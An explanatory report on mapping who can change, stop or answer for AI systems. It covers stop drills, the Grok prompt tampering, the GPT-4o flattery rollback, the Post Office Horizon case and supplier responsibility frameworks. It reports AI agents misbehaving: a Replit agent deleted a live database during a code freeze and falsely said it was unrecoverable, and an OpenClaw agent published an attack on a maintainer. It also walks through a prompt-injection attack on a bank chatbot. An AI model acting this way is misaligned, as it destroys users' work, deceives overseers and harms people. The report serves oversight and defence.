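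Companies also have reasons to present themselves well. A supplier that wants a contract is unlikely to disclose that nobody owns a control, and a customer that wants the product may not press for an answer. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations could go through an assessment just for show. One of the six outside experts they consulted could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment. If only confident organisations volunteer, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

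Still, answers written for outsiders can be of some use inside an organisation. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research that called registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", because filling them in prompted organisations to take stock of their algorithms and the risks. A supplier that has to name an owner for each of 247 controls may discover that some have none, whether or not it then says so in its answers.

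Neither the Avola workshops nor Kim and colleagues' trials included the people whose benefits or housing were at stake. De Troya and colleagues chose the ombudsman's office and civil society organisations partly because they already act for residents and have more of the expertise needed to challenge a decision. That is a reasonable way to get informed criticism in a three-hour workshop. But an ombudsman hears mostly from people who complain, and someone who wrongly believes that a refusal was correct will not complain.

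### When the answers disagree

Suppose an assessor asks five people connected with the bank's loan model who may halt it:

| Person asked | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit officer | The credit officer | The bank's policy |
| Compliance manager | The credit officer | The bank's policy |
| Data scientist | The credit officer | Called them during a fault last year |
| Loan reviewer | The head of IT | IT normally fixes software |
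| Night engineer | The vendor | The vendor's number is on the emergency sheet |

Three of the five agree with the policy, but writing only "credit officer" on the map would leave out the disagreement, which is also a finding. The loan reviewer and the night engineer may be the first to notice a fault, and both would call someone else first. Among the five people, both members of a pair would call the same party in only three of the ten possible pairs.

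The assessor next has to find out why the answers differ. People may mean different things by "halt". If the reviewer meant ignoring the model's recommendations and the engineer meant switching off the server, the map needs a row for each. The power to halt may also pass to someone else at night, in which case the engineer could be right and the policy incomplete. Or the bank may have made a clear decision and never told the people who would need to know.

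Two people think they can halt the model, so the assessor should also ask the head of IT and the vendor. If the vendor will act only on the credit officer's order, the vendor is the doer and the credit officer has the power to change the outcome. If the vendor believes it can halt the model on its own, the bank has an overlap it may not know about.

People may also say who should be responsible when the assessor asked who is. The loan reviewer might name the head of IT because IT ought to be in charge of stopping faulty software. Kim and colleagues' protocol reduces this confusion with separate questions about how responsibilities are divided and how they should be. The assessor can record the two answers in separate columns. A difference between them may show that the person named lacks the time or knowledge for the job. The MIT survey belongs only in the "should" column. Even if every expert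 gave the developer of a model a 5, the bank's vendor would not have to do anything that the law or its contract does not require.

To find these differences, the assessor has to question people separately and before showing them the official map. The Delphi method shares experts' answers with the group after the first round so that they can learn from one another and clear up misunderstandings. At the bank, the assessor is looking for misunderstandings. If the five people met first, the credit officer would probably quote the policy and the other four might agree. A joint meeting is more useful afterwards, when they can compare their conflicting answers and decide whom to call.

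Unanimous answers would not prove that the arrangement works. All five people might have named the credit officer because they had read the same policy, even though none of them had ever seen the officer stop the model.

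## Who can actually change the system, change its data or stop it?

The bank could check whether the credit officer can stop the loan model by asking the officer to stop a test copy and timing how long it takes. The officer's account might lack the necessary permission, or the officer might not know which of two similar screens controls the live model. Either problem would make the power-to-change column wrong, even if the policy and all five interviewees agreed on it.

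### Five parts of power

Power is easier to check in parts. To change or stop a system, a person needs all five of these:

| Part | Meaning | How the credit officer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | The organisation or a contract allows the person to act, or obliges others to obey them | The vendor takes orders only from the head of IT |
| Technical access | The person's account, or that of someone who will obey them, can make the change | The officer's login can display the model's settings but not alter them |
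| Information | The person hears about the problem and can see enough to judge it | The error report comes once a month |
| Skill | The person knows how to make the change and what it will do | The officer has never used the control panel |
| Time | The person can act before the harm becomes irreversible | The bank pays out loans minutes after the model approves them |

Stopping a model requires authority, access and current information, but one person does not need to have all three. An officer with the authority and an engineer with the access can stop it together, as long as the officer can reach the engineer. However, having more of one does not make up for lacking another. Even an officer with unlimited authority cannot prevent today's bad decisions if the latest error report they have is a month old.

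Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, adopt a rule for relating these parts that Flemisch and colleagues (2012) developed for automated vehicles. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Authority here means what someone is allowed to do. Ability covers the other four rows of the table: tools, information, skill and time. Flemisch and colleagues treat control separately, because a person may be allowed and able to act and still do nothing. Nobody can measure these quantities on a common scale, so the rule can guide a comparison of the columns but not a calculation.

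"Meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons, means that people should keep control of such systems and so remain morally responsible for what the systems do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that giving someone the final say is not enough. In one of their examples, software scores job applicants' video interviews and a manager decides whom to hire. The manager has authority but is not really exercising control if they sign off on the software's recommendations without assessing anyone, or if the scores arrive after the hiring has finished.

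An organisation could satisfy the rule that responsibility must not exceed power by building a system that nobody can stop and then announcing that nobody is responsible for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's reply to Matthias applies here too, so the map needs a row for the decision to build the system that way, with its own answerable party.

Flemisch and colleagues also broke their own rule on purpose. Their experimental car could brake by itself in emergencies that were too sudden for a human, but the driver could always override it because the law required that. They were more careful about handovers, because if the driver thinks the car is steering while the software treats the driver as being in control, nobody steers. The car gave up control only after detecting that the driver had taken over, for instance by pressing a pedal. A bank could do the same on its night shift by keeping the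 outgoing engineer in charge until the next one confirms they have taken over.

### Checking whether the power is real

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test for anyone an organisation calls accountable. The assessor lists the exact changes the person's role can authorise, alter, stop or reverse, then tries each one using that role's ordinary account. A demonstration by an administrator proves little, because an administrator can usually do everything. The assessor also records what the person could see at the time, which tools they used and when it would have been too late to act.

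For the bank's credit officer, the results might look like this (the example is invented):

| Change | Power on paper | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version goes live | Authorise | The vendor's update installed itself without waiting for approval |
| The approval threshold moves | Alter | The officer moved it in two minutes |
| The model keeps accepting applications | Stop | The officer stopped it, after IT spent 40 minutes resetting an expired password |
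| The bank refuses an applicant | Reverse | The officer could approve the loan on appeal, but only if the applicant complained |

Where the test fails, Jarmak says the organisation can either provide the missing authority, access, tools or time, or make someone else answerable who already has them. The first option has a limit, because each additional person who can alter a live system can also damage it. Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for the test is thin. It rests on one conceptual paper and one interview study of Tesla drivers. The procedure is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents failures.

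Access permissions are one of several kinds of record that can support the test, and they show who could make a change. The assessor should ask for a list of every account that can alter the model, its instructions or its data, including accounts held by vendors, former employees and automated programs. Comparing this list with the map will show which people on the map have no access and who has access but is missing from the map.

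**Change logs** show who has made changes. If a contractor who isn't on the map made three of the last ten changes to the loan model, the map is wrong. Logs are less useful when several people share an account, or when the logs record who logged in but not what they did. The assessor should also ask who can edit the log.

**Deployment approvals** need a separate test, because software may go live whether or not anyone approves it. Jarmak recommends rejecting a change in a safe copy of the system, then trying to get it through by every other route. The assessor should also switch off each component that the approval step relies on. Jarmak's own approval queue failed this kind of audit because scripts could bypass it when components were missing. Another of Jarmak's safeguards, meant to require proof of a fault before any code change, stopped working when a program it needed was missing.

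**Contract rights** matter when a supplier runs the system. The bank's contract may let it suspend the model "on request", but the assessor has to find out who may make the request, how quickly the supplier must comply and whether anyone there answers at weekends.

A **timed stop drill** tests everything at once. Suppose the loan model makes five decisions a minute, and a drill on a copy of it goes as follows:

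1. Staff take 20 minutes to notice a planted fault.
2. They take 15 minutes to reach the credit officer.
3. The officer takes 5 minutes to decide.
4. An engineer takes 10 minutes to log in and stop the model.

In those 50 minutes, the real model would have made 250 decisions. If the bank pays out ten minutes after an approval, it could still hold back any loans from the last 50 decisions, but it would already have paid out any loans approved in the other 200. The drill also shows that spending on better monitoring could save up to 20 minutes, while spending on a faster off switch could save ten at most.

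### The Grok prompt

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's message. In May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, such as why business software is hard to replace.

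According to an xAI statement published by VentureBeat, someone made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change broke its policies and circumvented its process for reviewing prompt changes. It answered for the incident as a company, without naming anyone. Grok produced a reply blaming a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of who edited its prompt.

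Changing Grok's prompt formally required a review, but at least one person could do it without one. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not alter them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI had already had a warning. In February, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed a new employee who had not absorbed the company's culture, Fortune (2025) reported, and added that the system was "working as it should" because users had spotted the line and xAI had removed it. The employee had not asked anyone at the company to confirm the change. Babuschkin treated this as a mistake by one person, but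 it also showed that one person could rewrite the live prompt alone. Whatever review xAI had by May, someone could still get around it.

Within two months of xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts, the published record turned out to be incomplete. On 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, and Grok started posting antisemitic messages. xAI blamed instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI was copying its prompts to the public list by hand, so outsiders who checked the list were not necessarily checking what Grok was running. Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

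The faulty update was active for 16 hours, KION reported. xAI froze Grok's account on X, but users could still talk to the chatbot in a private tab. Freezing the account and shutting down the chatbot are therefore separate ways to stop Grok, and a responsibility map should show who can do each. xAI said afterwards that it had removed the old code and restructured the system. Willison quotes the developer Ian Bicking, who questioned xAI's explanation because he doubted that a change of prompt could produce such extreme output from a model with proper safeguards. If Bicking is right, the people who trained the model also had some power over the outcome.

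### The testers at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. Three days later, the company began restoring the earlier version. Some of its expert testers had doubts before the release, but OpenAI went ahead because users who tried the model had responded well. FXStreet (2025) reported that OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

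In RACI terms, OpenAI consulted the testers but did not give them a veto, so whoever approved the launch could overrule them. Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' impressions. Like xAI, OpenAI answered as a whole company. It publicly gave the reasons for the decision but did not name the person who made it.

A veto might not have helped much, though. According to OpenAI, the testers said only that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were mainly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI's checks before release also included no test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A veto would have given the testers formal authority, but the people who already had authority would still have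 lacked information.

OpenAI was able to reverse its mistake fairly quickly. It first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then replaced the model. A stop drill should time both kinds of repair, since an organisation may be able to reduce a problem long before it can remove it.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. An assessor checking this promise would ask which person may block a launch and whether anyone has done so since.

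### The Post Office and its branch operators

The separation of power from answerability did much more harm at the UK Post Office, though the system involved was ordinary accounting software, not AI. From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, a system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied and supported. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally made the subpostmaster pay the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors, usually the Post Office itself, brought cases against more than 900 subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting.

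In December 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that Fujitsu staff had been able to insert, edit and delete branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone else could alter a branch's accounts remotely. The court also found that errors in the software had caused shortfalls that were not real.

Here is roughly how the map would have looked:

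| Task | Doer | Answerable party | Power to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a branch's transactions | Subpostmaster and staff | Subpostmaster | Subpostmaster and staff; Fujitsu |
| Correcting faults in Horizon | Fujitsu | Fujitsu, to the Post Office | Fujitsu |
| Explaining a shortfall | Subpostmaster | Subpostmaster | Fujitsu and the Post Office, which controlled the detailed records |

The prosecutions assumed that only people in the branch could have affected its accounts, so if money was missing, one of them must have taken it or made a mistake. If other people or faulty software could also have changed the accounts, a shortfall on the screen did not prove that anyone in the branch was to blame. This was true even without evidence that Fujitsu had altered that particular branch's figures. A list of the Fujitsu user accounts with access to branch data could have exposed the problem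 long before the trial did.

The Post Office agreed to pay the claimants £57.75 million. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 that cancelled hundreds more. By then, some of the people convicted had been to prison and others had died.

### Answering for a decision that AI made

The subpostmasters' responsibility was nominal, because they lacked the authority to intervene. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) include nominal responsibility among 20 conditions under which they think nobody can properly answer for an AI system unless the arrangement itself changes. They derived the conditions from 15 publications and interviews with 27 AI professionals (13 with technical backgrounds, seven with legal backgrounds and seven with mixed social and technical backgrounds).

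Nominal responsibility is one of the less well-supported conditions on the list. Nguyen and colleagues found it in three passages from the publications and three from the interviews, out of more than 500 passages. It could still be common, because they collected the interviews for a broader project and say that their counts do not measure how common anything is. AI professionals may also be the wrong people to ask, since someone who builds a lending model is less likely to experience nominal responsibility than someone who has to explain why loans were refused.

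In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the second position in the United States, each for about an hour and a half at their workplace. Six were doctors, five were bank employees and five did work that involved scheduling, hiring or similar management software. All had used an AI or automated decision system for at least three months.

The doctors still made the final decision, but at the banks the software approved or refused loans and the staff told customers the result. One banker said that when customers want to know why they were refused, "they're asking me", not the system. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and could offer the other only an apology. Two branch managers recalled refused customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical bills or natural disasters. In the managers' professional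 judgement, the decisions left out something important, but the software gave them little opportunity to add the context or change the result.

Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry". It is a form of what Sommerville described as responsibility without authority, but here the authority has moved to software. The bank staff also lacked information, which would be easier to supply than authority. They wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and what the customer could do to get a different answer.

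In the management group, some workers had formal authority that was burdensome to use. A recruiting director could reject the software's recommendation but then had to justify this to the team, while nobody had to justify following it. A test of permissions would not detect this problem, because the director's account would work. Jarmak's criteria for human approval, which come from Sterz and colleagues (2024), cover it because they require that a person be free to exercise judgement, without a forced default or an impossible workload. An assessor could check this by counting how often people depart from the software's recommendations and asking what happened to them afterwards.

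The study is small, and each kind of arrangement was studied in a different line of work. Lee and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the bankers' frustration came from the division of authority and how much came from banking, where staff had to explain unpopular lending decisions long before AI. They also did not interview the people who chose the software. Still, the bankers' accounts are specific and consistent, and describe the same position the subpostmasters were in, with far milder consequences.

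Human reviewers in government may often be in this position too. Green (2022), cited by Jarmak, compared 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally could not perform the oversight expected of them. Jarmak adds that this may not apply to software engineers, who can run tests and delay a change until they understand it.

### When an AI agent holds the access

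An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with an agent provided by the platform Replit. After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database of business executives, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change.

The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the database (Fortune, 2025). He could reverse the damage all along but nearly did not, because his information came from the agent that had caused it. People who oversee agents need a separate way to find out what an agent did and what they can undo.

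The case is easier to understand if we ask separately who granted the agent's access, who could revoke it and who answered for it.

Lemkin and Replit both gave the agent access to the live data. Lemkin let it work on his app, and Replit had designed the platform so that an agent developing an app could reach the app's live data. The app, the database and the agent were all on Replit's platform, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

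**Who could revoke the agent's access?** Lemkin could stop using the agent, and he had the authority to order a freeze. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the data after receiving it. Jarmak points out that, in general, a warning in a prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities. Replit could remove the agent's access to live data, and did so after the incident by automatically separating development databases from live ones. So before then, Lemkin probably had no easy way to keep the agent away from live data while it worked.

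Replit mainly answered for the deletion, since software cannot. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reported that he promised a refund, an investigation, better data restoration and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code. If the data had been lost for good, a refund would not have replaced it, and Lemkin would have had to explain the loss to anyone who relied on the app.

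Most of what the public knows about this case comes from posts by Lemkin and Masad. They agree on the main facts, but nobody independent appears to have examined the logs.

An agent complicates the power-to-change column because it can use a power without having any authority of its own. The map should list the agent as a doer, name the people who can limit or revoke its access, and record whose identity it uses. Suppose the bank gives an agent a powerful account that all its staff share. A junior employee could then ask the agent to change records that the employee could not change from their own account, and the log would show only the agent's account.

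Jarmak describes a data service that avoids this. The agent uses the account of whoever makes the request, so it can see only what that person may see, and the log records the person's name. The agent cannot change any data. The drawback is that some requests fail because the person lacks a permission that a shared account would have had, but somebody then has to decide whether the person should have it.

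The person running a stop drill should also cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, then check that nothing the agent started is still running. Closing the chat window may not stop a job the agent has already started, or other agents it has set to work.

In the worst case, nobody knows whom to ask to change or stop a system. Nguyen and colleagues examined an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run themselves. An OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a human-sounding identity, with its own blog and social media account, and the person running it was not identified for more than a week.

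The maintainer could change anything in matplotlib's code but had no control over the agent. The blog's host could perhaps have taken the attack down, but only the operator could have explained how they had set the agent up and why nobody was supervising it. An organisation cannot prevent strangers from running anonymous agents, but it can refuse to give any of its own agents an access key until someone has been named as responsible for the key and has shown that they can revoke it.

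## How is responsibility divided between AI suppliers and their customers?

A bank can order its own engineers to take part in a stop drill, but it needs contracts to secure the cooperation of the company that trained its loan model, the cloud company that runs the model and the firm that built the loan software around it. The bank may have a contract with only one of these companies.

### Contracts instead of orders

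Writers on accountability had already recognised that "many hands" produce an algorithmic system. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) added that the people involved increasingly work for separate organisations that pass data to one another. This spreads responsibility across companies, some of them in countries with different laws. Many customers also rent a system as a service, on terms that affect who is liable. Each company can see only part of the chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". Most proposed rules assume, as a reviewer for the legal website Jotwell notes, that somebody, such as the creator, vendor or deployer, can control the system, but there may be no such party in a supply chain.

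A contract generally binds only the companies that sign it. Suppose the bank buys its loan software from a developer, which rents the underlying model from a model provider. The developer has promised the bank 30 days' notice of any change to the model, but the model provider has promised the developer only 14. If the model provider gives 14 days' notice, it keeps its promise, but the developer can't keep its own. The bank can complain to the developer, but the developer had no control over the timing.

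Companies in the supply chain may also lack information about risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers may keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality, or may not realise that they have created a risk. A risk may also arise only when one company's technology interacts with another's, in which case every supplier could check its own part and find nothing wrong. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the responsibility of the organisation using the system. This is fair in principle, but the four criteria can point to different companies. For example, the model provider might have contributed most to a fault that the software developer could most easily have prevented.

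Building a system in-house does not necessarily avoid the problem, because in-house systems often have complex supply chains too (Brown, 2023, *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*). In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart the relationships between the organisations involved. Starting with 36 large model providers, they used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The relationships among the about 9,700 organisations in their data look more like a web than a chain, because a company can supply another in one deal and buy from it in the next.

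According to one entry, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger model. An IBM client could therefore depend on OpenAI without having a contract with it. Cen and colleagues checked 50 entries by hand and fully confirmed 45, so the data seems fairly accurate. But it leaves out private deals, so the bank would still have to ask its developer whose model it uses.

### Five layers and eight kinds of actor

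The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes securing agents as "a shared responsibility" of model developers, deployers and users. This description does not specify which of them should do what. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is more specific. It adapts a practice from cloud computing, where providers explain which parts of a service they secure and which the customer must secure. Its main rule is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party.

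The framework divides an AI system into five layers and identifies eight kinds of actor, one of which works in two layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Actors |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies, legal compliance, staff training | Governance teams; users |
| Information | Data and who may use it | Data providers |
| Application | The product built around the model | Application developers; providers of agent platforms |
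| Platform | Hosting and running the model | Platform providers; operators that serve models; providers of agent platforms |
| Model provider | The model, its training data and its known weaknesses | Model providers |

How much the customer has to do depends on what it buys. With **software as a service**, it buys a finished product such as ChatGPT. With a **platform**, such as Amazon's Bedrock, it builds its own application on a model that somebody else hosts. With **infrastructure**, it rents computers and runs a model on them itself. The duties shift roughly as follows:

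| Layer | Software | Platform | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Information | Customer governs its data; supplier encrypts it | The same | Customer |
| Application | Supplier builds it; customer configures it | Customer | Customer |
| Platform | Supplier | Supplier runs it; customer chooses and adapts the model | Customer, except for the hardware |
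| Model | Supplier | Supplier provides it; customer evaluates it | Customer chooses it and answers for its safety |

The Coalition for Secure AI also puts platforms for building agents in a separate category. On these platforms, the customer defines what an agent may do and when a person must step in, while the supplier provides the means of stepping in.

This table draws on the framework's appendix, which is clearer than the summary in its main text. For rented infrastructure, the summary labels every layer both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". Both labels cannot be right, because the summary's key defines "customer-owned" to mean that the provider offers no default controls.

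A service may also combine several suppliers. Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, worked out who is responsible for each layer when a company uses Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic runs the platform if the company buys Claude directly, and Amazon runs it if the company buys Claude through Bedrock. If the company's application runs on Cloudflare's servers and sends requests to Anthropic, the two suppliers share the platform layer. Chuvala keeps to the rule of one accountable party by dividing the work more finely, so that Cloudflare answers for keeping the application running and Anthropic for keeping the model available. This settles who answers for each part, but the company's customers only notice whether the whole service works.

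### What the RACI tables leave open

The framework's appendix includes four RACI-style tables covering 17 tasks. They use "support" and "not involved" in place of "consulted" and "informed". Every task has exactly one accountable party, as a RACI matrix usually requires.

Five of the tasks have no responsible party. They include the detection of AI tools that staff use without permission and the model's safety and security systems. Presumably the accountable party is also meant to do the work, but a buyer and a supplier could interpret the omission differently.

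Another problem concerns fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. According to the tables, the application developer does this and the model provider answers for it. If the bank's developer fine-tuned a model on biased lending records, the model provider would answer for a result it did not produce and might not know about. Elsewhere, the appendix assigns decisions about fine-tuning to the customer. A contract should state who is responsible for fine-tuning instead of copying the table.

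The framework's RACI tables have columns for only five kinds of party, and data providers are not one of them. The people who kept the patient records in the diabetes case would therefore have no column, even though they would count among the framework's eight actors.

### A chatbot that gives away personal data

The framework's main example is a prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that an AI model mistakes for an instruction. Imagine it happening to a chatbot on the bank's website:

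1. An attacker types a message telling the chatbot to ignore its rules and list other customers' addresses.
2. The model treats the message as an instruction and requests the addresses from a database.
3. The chatbot's account has permission to read every customer's record, so the database returns them.
4. Nothing checks the reply before the attacker receives it.

The Coalition for Secure AI divides accountability between four parties. The last column below is an inference from their roles:

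| Party | Answers for | Power to change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How easily injected text fools the model; documenting known weaknesses | The model and its documentation |
| Platform provider | Keeping customers' systems separate, so that an attack does not spread | The hosting infrastructure |
| Application developer | Safeguards, checks on input and limits on access to data | The chatbot's code and permissions |
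| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access and preparing for incidents | Its data rules; whether the chatbot stays online |

The investigators can then ask which party's safeguards failed and who must repair them. The developer's row probably matters most. If the chatbot had been able to read only the logged-in customer's record, the attacker would not have obtained anyone else's address, even after fooling the model completely. The model provider could make such attacks less likely to succeed, but the bank would be unwise to rely on the provider's safeguards alone.

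One company can act as more than one of the four parties. If the bank built the chatbot itself, it would also take on the responsibilities in the developer's row. If it bought a finished chatbot, one supplier might have the responsibilities in the first three rows.

Who answers may also depend on where the malicious text came from. An attacker could hide it in a document that the chatbot looks up to prepare a reply. According to the framework's table of prompt types, the customer answers for such documents on rented infrastructure, and the application developer answers for them in finished software. On a platform, responsibility is "shared", which seems to break the rule of one accountable party. The table also has the customer answer for whatever users type, even in finished software. The bank would then answer for the attacker's message even though the supplier might be the only one able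 to filter it.

Each party in the example answers for its own safeguards, but none is named as answering for the leak as a whole. The people whose addresses leaked would probably complain to the bank, since it is the only one of the four they know. Something similar happened to Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026), but it lost the case in 2024 and had to pay $812.02. Deciding who answers for each part does not settle whether one party should always answer for the whole outcome.

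### Evidence and a timetable

The framework lists evidence that a customer can request to check that its suppliers are doing their part. A model provider should supply a description of the model and its training data, and the results of bias tests and simulated attacks. A platform provider should supply an independent security audit, a summary of attempts to break into its systems and its promised response times after an incident. The customer also needs its own evidence, such as an AI policy, a list of risks and training records.

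The more independently an agent acts, the more evidence there should be. If people approve or supervise the agent's work, the company should test every quarter that they can override the agent. If the agent acts alone and people handle only exceptions, the company should test the agent's off switch monthly or after each deployment.

The timetable has three phases:

- **30 days:** list all AI systems and suppliers, find unclear boundaries, and compare existing contracts with the framework.
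- **90 days:** set up a committee with a lead for each layer, add responsibility matrices to supplier contracts, and rehearse an incident with the suppliers.
- **12 months:** review the boundaries regularly and revise them after incidents or changes in the law.

The second phase allows only a month for updating the contracts. A large bank might manage this with a small developer, but a small firm is unlikely to persuade a cloud company to rewrite its standard terms at all.

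The framework sets no penalties and leaves liability and remedies to the law, contracts and company policy, so a supplier that accepts the "accountable" label might still pay nothing when it fails. A customer therefore needs a contract that states what happens if, for example, the model provider conceals a known weakness.

### Three controls in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), the catalogue of 247 controls behind the AI-CAIQ questionnaire, is more detailed. Its five supply-chain roles are the model provider, the cloud provider, the application provider, the customer and the "orchestrated service provider", which runs a platform for connecting and managing models. It has no separate role for data providers either.

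The coalition wants a single accountable party for each activity, but the Cloud Security Alliance marks some controls as shared. In the alliance's older matrix for cloud services, a shared control may be one that the customer and provider must carry out together, such as agreeing on a contract, or one that each must carry out separately, such as keeping its own list of suppliers (*Implementing CCM*, 2025). A map should record which is meant.

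The alliance's guidelines for customers show how the work divides for three controls:

| Control | Suppliers' part | Customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt differentiation | Mark instructions, data and users' text so that the model can tell them apart; test this with hostile messages | Check the suppliers' method through audits or documents before adopting the product |
| Bill of materials | List the models, data, software and services in the product, with their versions and licences | Request the list when buying and after major changes; look for insecure or outdated parts |
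| Service agreement | Agree on how to handle changes, monitoring, incidents, audits and the end of the service | Agree on the same; also seek control of its data and remedies for losses |

Prompt differentiation is a defence against the attack on the bank's chatbot. The guidelines give all four kinds of supplier the same general advice, although their abilities differ. The model provider can train the model to treat marked text differently, while the application provider decides how to mark each message. A cloud provider that only rents out computers may be unable to do either. Each supplier might assume that another is responsible, so the bank should ask who adds the markers and who tests that they work.

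A **bill of materials** can extend the accountability horizon. If the bank's chatbot depends on a model from a company the bank has never dealt with, the list should name that company. But the list gives the bank no power over the model, and one from last year may name a version the supplier has since replaced.

The bank can gain some power through the **service agreement**. Its required terms include a process for managing changes and a right to audit the supplier. The bank could use these terms to demand notice of a new version and time to test it. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that customers appoint one owner for supplier risk, another for legal compliance and a third for how the AI fits into the business. At a small firm, one person would probably hold all three posts and could easily be overloaded.

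Following the matrix is not the same as obeying the law. Bregkou reports that the EU AI Act fully covers only 50 of the matrix's 247 controls, partly covers 112 and does not cover the other 85. Many of those 85 concern ordinary security, such as protecting data centres. Because the comparison measures how much of the matrix appears in the Act, it does not show how much of the Act a company would satisfy by following the matrix.

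### The Agent Owner

An agent can pass work to another agent, keep information between sessions and use other organisations' tools. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) extends the matrix to cover this. It assigns the existing controls to ten layers of an agent system and adds an "Agent Owner", who has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does. The owner still answers for the results after hiring suppliers or when the agent gives tasks to sub-agents.

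The coalition's framework instead assigns accountability by an agent's level of autonomy. It has six levels, from systems that only provide information to systems whose decisions people review afterwards. At the two lowest levels, the user or organisation is accountable for the agent's actions. At the middle two, the application developer is accountable for its behaviour. At the top two, the developer shares that accountability with the provider of the agent platform, an exception to the rule of one accountable party. The organisation using the agent remains accountable for setting its limits.

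The coalition gives the example of an agent that negotiates supply contracts for a financial firm. The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the developer for the safeguards on what it may agree to, and the firm for the business rules and for deciding when a person must be involved. If the agent accepted terms that the firm never authorised, the firm would, under the coalition's framework, investigate which part failed and hold the party responsible for that part accountable. Under the alliance's model, the firm would answer for the agent's action whichever part failed, if it is the Agent Owner, although it could still seek compensation from a supplier.

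When a single owner is responsible for an agent, outsiders can more easily find somebody to answer them. The maintainer whom an anonymous agent attacked had nobody to ask for more than a week. The owner also has a good reason to supervise the agent, or not to use it. But the owner may be unable to change the model or the platform, and the suppliers of these may take less care if they expect the owner to be blamed. Holding the owner responsible is therefore fairer when the owner can at least limit the agent's access and stop it. Jason Lemkin could not reliably do this with the agent that deleted his database.

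OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*, a guide for companies that use agents, states that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". This is close to the Agent Owner rule if the deployer is the owner. It also serves the interests of suppliers such as OpenAI, because it places responsibility on their customers.

### Who wrote the frameworks and who uses them

Both organisations behind these frameworks have suppliers among their members. Staff from Cisco, Intel and Meta contributed to the coalition's framework, and people from Google, Amazon and Anthropic reviewed it. Suppliers know how these systems work, and a division of duties would be of little use if they refused to accept it. However, a small business or a person whose data leaked would have had less influence on the framework.

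The coalition makes model providers accountable for a model's safety systems, for filtering harmful content and even for fine-tuning that others carry out. Suppliers benefit more clearly from the framework's lack of penalties than from how it divides responsibility. The coalition's stated focus is security, and it excludes fairness and consumer privacy, so the framework does not cover everything that could go wrong with a bank loan.

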